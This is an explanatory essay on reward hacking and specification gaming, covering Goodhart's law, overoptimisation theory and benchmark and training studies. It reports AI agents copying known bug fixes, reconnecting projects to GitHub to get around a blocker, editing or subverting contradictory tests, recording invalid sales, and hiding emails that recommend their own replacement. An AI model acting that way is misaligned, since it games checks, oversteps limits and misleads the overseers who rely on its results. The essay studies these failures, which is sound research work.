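| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system was neglecting revenue and engagement. After the middle row, each further gain on the proxy does more harm than good because it reduces diversity and well-being. An agent too weak to get past that row would look successful.

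In the table the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall arbitrarily low when two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be impossible or undesirable. This is usually the case when people gain less and less from each extra unit of an attribute while each unit takes no fewer resources to produce. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to get very bad before it reaches its minimum. The result then holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise, as long as it keeps optimising.

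The theorem fits open-ended scores such as revenue better than it fits a set of tests. In the model, the robot can always raise its proxy score by taking resources from something else. But a correct sorting function already passes every visible test, so hard-coding the answers cannot raise the score further.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the problem in another form. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The common modern version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, summarises four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished:

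- *Regressional*: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest score partly selects for error. A team that drafts basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads to unusual cases, where the relation that held among ordinary cases no longer does.
- *Causal*: something else causes both the proxy and the goal, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. Informative answers may be longer, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
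- *Adversarial*: the agent actively manipulates the proxy.

An agent can run into the first three just by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Manipulating the proxy takes more ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. It excluded adversarial strategies because its models were not powerful enough to carry them out, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

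The harm done by selecting for high scores depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model in which a candidate's score (the measure) equals its quality (the goal) plus an error. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The expected gap between score and quality grows from 2 to 3, but selecting for a higher score still yields better work on average.

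Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit worth 100 extra points. An agent that keeps the best of 10 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and the agent will keep a candidate with the exploit however poor the rest of the work is. The paper proves a related result for errors that follow a power law, where very large errors are rare but not negligible. If extreme values are more common in the error than in the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime. In its weak regime further selection becomes useless, and in its benign regime selection continues to help.

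A capable agent searching for high scores in effect samples more candidate solutions, so it should encounter the evaluator's rare errors more often. Whether this leads to worse work depends on how common large errors are in that evaluator, which is hard to know in advance.

### The evaluator does not have to stay the same

The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption that both agents face the same evaluator. Developers can hide tests, add new ones or use a better model as the judge, so the agent's ability has to be compared with the evaluator's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of both sides' capabilities. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models against lists of criteria, a stronger verifier reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

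Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how updating the proxy could help. The person chooses a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, lets the robot work for a short time, then chooses again. In the table, this would mean changing the proxy around the middle row, before further gains became harmful. This guarantees improvement until the most important attributes matter equally, but only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between updates. An agent that works faster therefore needs more frequent supervision. If the robot might waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

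Updating an evaluator also requires information that the old one did not have. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete training record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look statistically the same if every accepted answer were correct. More verdicts from the same verifier therefore cannot show which accepted answers are wrong, or whether any are. A person who reads the sorting function and notices that it contains only three answers adds information from outside that record. In the paper's experiments, auditing some of the accepted answers provided enough information to reduce accepted errors and increase the number of correct answers.

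Evaluation may also become more expensive as agents gain tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and that some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools adds another, because the agent has to combine them properly. If every pair matters, the smallest possible count for T tools is

N(T) = T + T(T − 1)/2

Five tools then give 15 aspects, and twenty give 210. A team that builds three checks for each tool could cover all 15 aspects with five tools, but only 60 of the 210 (29%) with twenty. The proof shows that coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

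A single test of the finished product might cover all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang argue that such a test would lose the most information, because a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This seems too strong, because the designer's true objective in their own model is also a single number, and an agent scored on exactly that number would have no reason to neglect anything. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute it. Their count also concerns tools rather than the ability of the model that uses them, although people tend to give capable models more tools.

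An evaluator can become less accurate while its code stays the same. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that training a robot against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives, so the verifier's original accuracy may no longer apply. The survey recommends rescoring the robot's results with a panel of verifiers that were not used to train it. Wang and Huang conjecture, but do not prove, that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work difficult to assess than from improving it. Their conjecture assumes that an evaluator never covers more of the work as the agent becomes more capable, an assumption their theorems do not need.

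### More ways need not mean more use

Several of the theoretical results assume that an agent will take any route that scores well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone do serious damage. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic outcomes, but suitably limiting its capability leads to valuable ones.

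That model, however, assumes that the agent knows its environment and always chooses whatever maximises the objective, so the agent always takes a shortcut that scores better. The result may not apply to a language model trained partly to follow instructions. And on a pass-or-fail test, even a pure maximiser has no reason to prefer a shortcut to an honest pass unless the shortcut is easier or more certain.

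Wang and Huang's model allows for an agent that partly shares the designer's aims. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose the designer values two aspects of quality equally, but the evaluator measures only one of them and gives it the same weight as the designer does. Suppose also that the quality of each aspect equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent with λ = 0.5 then spends 80% of its effort on the measured aspect, and one with λ = 0.1 spends 55%. In this version of the model, a more capable agent, which has more effort to spend, still puts less of it into the unmeasured aspect, but quality rises on both.

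Capability also makes honest success easier. A competent programmer can sort a list in one line, which is quicker than finding the test file and copying three answers from it. Capability can also help an agent understand what the user intends. An agent that understands why someone wants a sorting function has less reason to think that copying three answers is enough.

*SpecBench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, gives some support for this. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on held-out tests, so the gap between their visible and held-out results was smaller. The paper attributes this to a better grasp of the design the specification called for. Some of the difference may reflect skill at implementation, since a weak model may understand the design and still fail to build it. Even the strongest models still had a gap.

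A model can also be able to exploit an evaluator but not always do so. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters appeared to strengthen their ability to predict the evaluator. Safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking that this ability made possible.

### A worked model

A simple calculation shows how these effects can pull against each other. Suppose an agent first tries to do a task honestly, and succeeds with probability h. If it fails, it finds a shortcut with probability s, and having found one, takes it with probability p. In the terms used earlier, s is exposure and p is propensity. Every honest success passes, and so does every shortcut. The agent then passes faithfully with probability h and unfaithfully with probability (1 − h)sp, which gives

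unfaithful share of passes = (1 − h)sp / (h + (1 − h)sp)

Moya and colleagues call the same quantity the "hacked share". The numbers below are invented, and p is 0.5 throughout.

| | h | s | Faithful passes per 10,000 tasks | Unfaithful passes per 10,000 tasks | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 175 | 5.5% |
| Strong agent, same tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9,000 | 300 | 3.2% |
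| Strong agent, harder tasks | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 41% |

On the same tasks, the strong agent is twelve times as likely to find a shortcut when it needs one. It produces more unfaithful passes in total, but each pass is more likely to be genuine because the agent rarely fails when it attempts the task honestly. If its success leads people to give it harder work, its honest success rate might drop back to 30% while it remains just as good at finding shortcuts. Two in five of its passes would then be false, even though it would be no more inclined to cheat than before and no better at it.

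The odds that a pass is unfaithful make the balance easier to see:

unfaithful passes / faithful passes = ((1 − h) / h) × s × p

On the same tasks, s is 12 times higher for the strong agent than for the weak one, but (1 − h)/h is 21 times lower, so the odds are lower. If the strong agent had succeeded honestly on only 80% of those tasks, its unfaithful share would have been 7%, which is higher than the weak agent's. The two shares would be equal if the strong agent's honest success rate were about 84%. Lower propensity could also offset the harder tasks, but p would have to fall from 50% to about 4% to bring the share back down to 5.5%.

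A better evaluator would also help. If it caught 90% of the shortcuts on the harder tasks, the unfaithful share of the remaining passes would fall from 41% to 6.5%.

The model leaves out agents that look for the shortcut first. Such an agent cheats whenever it finds a shortcut and is willing to use it, and works honestly otherwise, so the unfaithful share of its passes becomes sp / (sp + (1 − sp)h). With the same numbers, the weak agent's share is 7.9%, and the strong agent's is 32% on the same tasks and 59% on the harder ones. The strong agent's share is now higher even on the same tasks, because it no longer tries to do the work honestly before looking for a shortcut. Its pass rate on the original tasks is 93% whichever it tries first, so someone who saw only the passes could not tell which kind of agent they had.

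The model also treats h, s and p as independent, but an agent may be more willing to take a shortcut after repeated failures, or less willing when it understands the request better. The model leaves out honest mistakes that pass, such as the sorting function that drops repeated numbers, and treats every shortcut as equally harmful.

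## What happens to the gap when optimisation gets stronger?

Theory allows a stronger agent to have a wider or a narrower gap, so it takes experiments to find out which happens. Researchers can keep a task and its evaluator fixed and make the agent better at scoring well. They have done this in four main ways:

- *Model size*: the number of parameters in the network.
- *Training steps*: how much reinforcement learning the model receives.
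- *Reasoning effort*: how much text a finished model can write to itself before acting.
- *Search*: how many candidate answers a system generates before keeping the one that scores best.

A result about one way of strengthening optimisation may not hold for another. For example, a larger model may understand the request better, while a longer training run optimises the same model further for the score.

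### Nine flawed rewards

The early experiments used small networks trained from scratch. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents in four simulated environments, where they controlled cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The paper defined a true reward for each task, then trained agents on a total of nine proxies that differed from the true rewards. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced one consideration with a related one, and one measured traffic speed only near a junction.

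They mainly varied model size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, while the proxy reward generally rose.

In one traffic task, the true aim included short commutes, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge a car from a slip road onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose that merging makes all 21 cars travel at 90 km/h, whereas stopping one car lets the other 20 travel at 100 km/h. Stopping the car raises the average to 2,000/21, or about 95 km/h, so it scores higher on the proxy even though that car never completes its commute.

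The true reward dropped sharply at the network size where this behaviour appeared. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden shift a *phase transition*, and they found one for four of the five harmful proxies. Studying only the smaller networks would have given little warning. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted network. On at least one of the five tasks, every detector they reported had less than a 60% chance of ranking a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

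They tested three other kinds of capability, each in one environment. Longer training on Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky flying too lightly, first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More infection tests had a similar but slight effect in the epidemic simulation.

With the other four proxies, larger networks did no such harm. One of these proxies rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks typically flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents scored well on the proxy by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

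The diabetes result depends on which objective is treated as the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, but many patients would presumably prefer it.

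A proxy can look sound and still fail under optimisation. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards across an agent's runs and found that it was negative for only one proxy. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start, but still high.

### Searching against a learned judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, studies *reward models*, which are evaluators, like the one in the robot-claw task, fitted to people's choices between two answers. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

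They used two methods, *best-of-n* search and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n search, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Only reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the optimised distribution of answers differs from the original one. For best-of-n search it depends only on the number of candidates:

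KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 candidates this gives 5.9, and with 60,000 it gives 10.0. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in gold score closely follows

R(d) = d(a − bd)

The first term, ad, is a steady gain from choosing better answers. The second, bd², is a loss that starts small and grows faster than the gain. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the answers are no better than the model's original ones.

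The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.1, and assumes that the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d. Real proxy scores are less regular, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for them.

| d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

As with the bell-curve errors, the gap grows while the answers are still improving, which they do here until d = 5. The gold score is 2.1 at one point before this peak and again at one point after it. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so someone who watched only the proxy would not know when to stop.

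How much search is safe depends heavily on b. With these values, reaching the peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion candidates, so a search would stop long before then. If b were 0.3, the peak would come at d = 1.7, after only about 43 candidates. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

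Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so equal values of d do not mean equal optimisation under the two methods. Penalising movement away from the starting model had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

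### Does a larger model exploit the judge more?

Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model's weaknesses sooner. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. The researchers saw similar results with a much larger reward model.

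This brief test covered only two model sizes, and none of the models could deliberately manipulate the judge, but it is still evidence against the idea that size alone widens the gap. The results may differ from those for the traffic networks because of what each model had learned beforehand. A larger language model has already learned more about what a good answer looks like, whereas the traffic networks learned only from the proxy. In the work on direct alignment, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length.

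In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They adapted a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 into text for the models to play. In some of the puzzles, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures how well it did what the designers wanted. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum on both measures and showed no gap of the kind that appeared later. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise the observed reward.

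One puzzle is a miniature of CoastRunners. The agent earns a reward for crossing arrows on a track in the right direction, so it can collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Models of all four sizes learned to do this. At 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the puzzle, completed laps and averaged 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden score. The shortcut earned about as much observed reward as doing the task properly, and training reinforced it before the trained models had tried anything else.

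In another puzzle, the shortest path crosses a tile where the agent is penalised only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the violation either way. The smaller models took the shortcut and had hidden scores near zero. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a hidden score of about 10 and an observed reward of about 25. The largest model did better on what the designers wanted, with a hidden score of about 25, and its observed reward was about 40. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at the largest size, but in these rounded figures it is about 15 points for both models. The largest model's training on both puzzles stopped early because of the cost, so its results might have changed with more training.

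Changes to the training method did not prevent the supervisor shortcut. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it, and giving the model a longer record of its own moves made no difference.

The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal, so some failures may reflect missing information. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, another large model, to complete laps, its hidden score on the boat puzzle rose from −9 to 22. That was still less than half the score its "Thinking" counterpart achieved without that instruction.

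### Finding an exploit and choosing to use it

Model size can also limit which exploits an agent finds. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and each type has a checker that accepts it. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment. In a harder one, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers. A separate, secure checker tests whether the program really works.

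The researchers fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 4B, with 4 billion parameters, failed to find many of them. Its honest programs also tended to fail on unusual inputs, but a checker with too few tests accepted those programs.

The larger models also differed in how often they used exploits without being asked. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B, which has more parameters, did so in less than 5%.

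EleutherAI had earlier tried to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly with the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. The models learned it very slowly unless the prompt asked for exploits. In one run, the difference between the exploitable and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the programs that contributed to this difference were honest attempts that contained mistakes. More training steps therefore do not reliably produce a large gap within a practical length of training.

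*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports high hack rates for the same family of models in another environment: 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for Qwen3-8B when the researchers did nothing to prevent hacking. The environments and training methods differed, so we cannot attribute the contrast to one cause. But a 4-billion-parameter model is evidently large enough to hack at a high rate when a shortcut is accessible.

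### Before and after reasoning training

Developers use reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings for testing how this training affects finished models. In each setting, a model can score well by doing something its users would not want.

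| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Omitting the link more often for a hostile customer than for a friendly one |
| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty description | Inventing an answer without saying that the task is missing |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the model more often than one about replacing a different assistant |
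| Sales | Record confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming | Solve a problem whose tests include one wrong answer | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Hard programming | The same, with a harder problem | The same |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Answer a question after being told that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points | Choosing that answer |
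| Multiple choice between actions | Choose between an undesirable action with a high reward and a desirable one without it | Choosing the undesirable action |

The programming settings closely resemble the sorting task with a typing error in its test. Most of the shortcuts take little skill, so the researchers can compare how often weak and strong models use them. The revealed-score setting is harder to interpret, because a model might reasonably infer that whoever set the question wants the answer that earns the points.

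The comparison covered four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after further training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 100% could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The 32% increase was in a pair of OLMo models whose earlier version had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. Among the other three pairs, the smallest increase was 56%, between DeepSeek V3 and R1. The average increase was 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and 43% in the other five.

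This is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning makes shortcuts more common, because the two models in each pair share an origin and face the same tasks. It does not isolate a change in the models' tendency to take shortcuts, however. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to exploit it, so part of the increase there must come from greater ability. The researchers also lacked access to the training data, so they could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar shortcuts or had picked up a general style of reasoning that made shortcuts more likely.

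*Countdown-Code* helps answer that question because it controlled the models' training. It measured them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training environment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose from 0.03 at the start to 0.38 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was still only 0.03 after fine-tuning, but rose to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. In this case, hacking learned in one environment carried over to other tasks.

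### More time to reason

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, without further training. For some models, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) and high effort meant 16,000. For others, they used the developer's own effort settings. More reasoning could reduce gaming if it leads a model to reject a shortcut it would otherwise take, or increase gaming if the model needs the extra reasoning to find the shortcut.

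All six models gamed the task more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. The overall effect of effort is positive but weak, and no single explanation fits all these results.

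The boat puzzle is a small example in the other direction. Çağatan and Zhao report that GPT-5-mini's hidden score rose from 12.7 at medium effort to 21.2 at high effort. They treat the two scores as comparable because both are far below the 48 scored by the model that completed laps, but extra reasoning did not make the result worse.

### Training a coding agent for longer

With longer training, the same model can also find new ways to earn rewards. The Qwen Team trains coding agents on bug fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a project as it was before someone fixed a bug, and earns a reward if its fix passes the tests. Because the original fix is often public, an agent can pass by finding and copying it.

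The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team removed the project's connection to its online copy and the parts of its history that could reveal the fix. Later in training, the agent learned to get around this by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading the history with other tools. The agent needed the network to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on. They blocked any command that combined a link to a project with a tool for fetching it, and told the agent that this was prohibited.

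With the blocker in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. They inspected records of the agent's work and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking. The model's size did not change during this training, so the new routes came from further optimisation of the same network.

*The Verification Horizon* reports figures for a similar comparison. A monitor examined each attempt for suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found any. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table averages the results over three sets of repair tasks. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

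| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Suspicious share of passes | 42% | 0.9% |

On the tests alone, the monitored agent looks almost eight points worse, but it passed without suspicious behaviour far more often. The training curves show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of clean passes fell sharply. In Moya and colleagues' mathematical account, the essential condition for this is that accepted errors increase faster than correct answers decrease.

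In another analysis, the team examined attempts by an agent whose environment already had some protections. About 60% of attempts passed overall, compared with 72% when the agent retrieved a ready-made solution and only 41% when it tampered with the testing software. Reinforcement learning would therefore tend to favour copying solutions over tampering. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an agent may be more likely to tamper when it is stuck on a hard task.

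Changing the evaluator can change which shortcuts are rewarded. When the team trained models to build web pages, judges that looked at source code and still images rewarded longer code, and the models learned to write longer code. A judge that operated the finished page in a browser led to better results without making the code longer.

The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model grows more capable, so evaluators must improve alongside the models they judge. The repair experiments support this conclusion for one kind of evaluator under continued training. The conclusion is too strong for narrow tasks that can be checked completely, such as sorting.

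The monitor's figures also need caution, because the same monitor shaped the training and measured the result. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, the attempt would count as clean. The monitor might also flag an agent that searched for the original fix but still wrote its own solution. A separate evaluator would give a better estimate of the gap. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used one in a study of automatic checkers for mathematics. At intervals during training, the researchers asked GPT-4o, which had no part in setting the reward, to judge answers to 1,000 training questions. The scores it gave fell steeply towards the end of training and diverged from the training reward, which showed that the model being trained was exploiting its checker.

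## Do more capable models cheat more often?

The training experiments strengthened one model at a time. Researchers have also compared finished models, which is closer to the choice a user faces. These comparisons are harder to interpret because models from different developers differ in training and harness as well as capability. Five of them are relevant to whether more capable models cheat more often, and their results conflict.

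*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no faithful solution could pass. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) measured how often agents looked up the known fix for an old bug instead of working it out. Jain's report comes from Cursor, which sells an AI coding product, and includes Cursor's own model. The other three comparisons are *SpecBench*, AISI's computer-security exercises, and CheatBench (Phan and colleagues).

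| Study | Tasks | What counts as cheating | Yardstick of capability | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | 452 programming tasks with altered tests | Passing the tests, which no faithful solution can do | Score on the unaltered tasks | 8 | Stronger models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than an older one |
| *SpecBench*, May 2026 | 30 programs to build from scratch | No direct count: the gap between visible and held-out tests | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 8 | Stronger models have smaller gaps |
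| Jain, June 2026 | Repairs of old bugs in public projects | Retrieving the known fix | None stated: compares successive versions | 6 | Rises across Claude Opus versions, but not across GPT versions |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer-security exercises | Attempting something out of scope or against the rules | None named | 5 | No clear trend |
| Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | Ten categories, from mathematics to board games | Mostly, attempting to use a planted shortcut | None | 9, plus 2 earlier ones | The earlier models cheat less on matched tasks |

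### When no honest solution can pass

In ImpossibleBench, a language model altered the tests of existing tasks, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a second test that required a different answer for the same input. With the second kind of change, the sorting function would have to return both [1, 2, 3] and [1, 3, 2] for [3, 1, 2]. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. The agents could still edit the test files, and they had up to ten attempts.

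GPT-5, which did best on the unaltered tasks, passed 76% of the bug repairs that had one wrong expected answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but the Claude models are an exception, since the two newer and more capable ones cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models showed less improvement of this kind. (Carlini works at Anthropic, which develops Claude.)

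These rates measure how often a model cheats when honest work has already failed. Impossible tests set *h*, the chance of honest success in the earlier worked model, to zero for every model. That removes the main reason a strong model might need fewer shortcuts. Suppose a strong model can't complete 10% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on 76% of those, while a weak one can't complete 50% honestly and cheats on 48% of those. The strong model would cheat on 7.6% of ordinary tasks and the weak one on 24%, even though the strong model cheats more often on the impossible tests.

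The measured cheating rate also depends on how skilled an agent is at cheating. An agent counts as cheating only if it passes the tests, and a repair task usually has many sound tests beside the altered one, so the agent may have to fix the real bug as well as get round the altered test. A weak agent that tried this and failed would count as honest. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which fits this explanation, although others are possible.

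Phan and colleagues object that contradictory tests can lead an agent to make a repair that it openly discloses. In one of the published examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered a test that required two references to the same class to differ. The model reversed the test and added a comment explaining why the original was wrong. This broke the instruction to leave the tests alone, but a programmer who read the file would have learned of the error. In another example, which counts the same toward the cheating rate, GPT-5 wrote an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory expectations both passed.

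Which model cheats more depends on how clearly the instructions address the conflict and on whether the agent can hand the task to a person. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under loose instructions. Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5's rate was 1% and o3's was 33%. Zhong and colleagues also let agents hand a flawed task to a person. On repairs with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate started at about 50% and fell much less. GPT-5 therefore cheated more than Opus 4.1 without this option but less with it.

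Several CheatBench tasks are also impossible to complete honestly, but the agent cannot easily tell. In one, the agent must count about a thousand jigsaw pieces by eye, and the checker accepts only a planted number, not the true count. In the writing task, only a near-copy of the other candidate's text earns a tie. Phan and colleagues wanted success to look possible so that agents would not treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it. Their rates are much less ambiguous than ImpossibleBench's, but they too are little help in estimating how often a strong agent would need a shortcut in ordinary work.

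### When the agent could have done the work

An agent may copy an answer that it could have worked out. Jain used an auditing agent to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from public projects. The auditing agent judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and searched the project's stored history for it in 9%.

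Cursor then removed the history and blocked network access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 14 tasks in every 100. If 63% of the original passes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55 tasks in every 100, so the model could probably have solved about 41 of those 55 by itself. It behaved like the agent in the worked model that looks for the shortcut first, and greater skill does little to stop such an agent from cheating.

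The table shows results on a related set, SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at the highest effort setting tested. The restricted score measures programming ability better because it excludes most of the copying.

| | Open access | Restricted access | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
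| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

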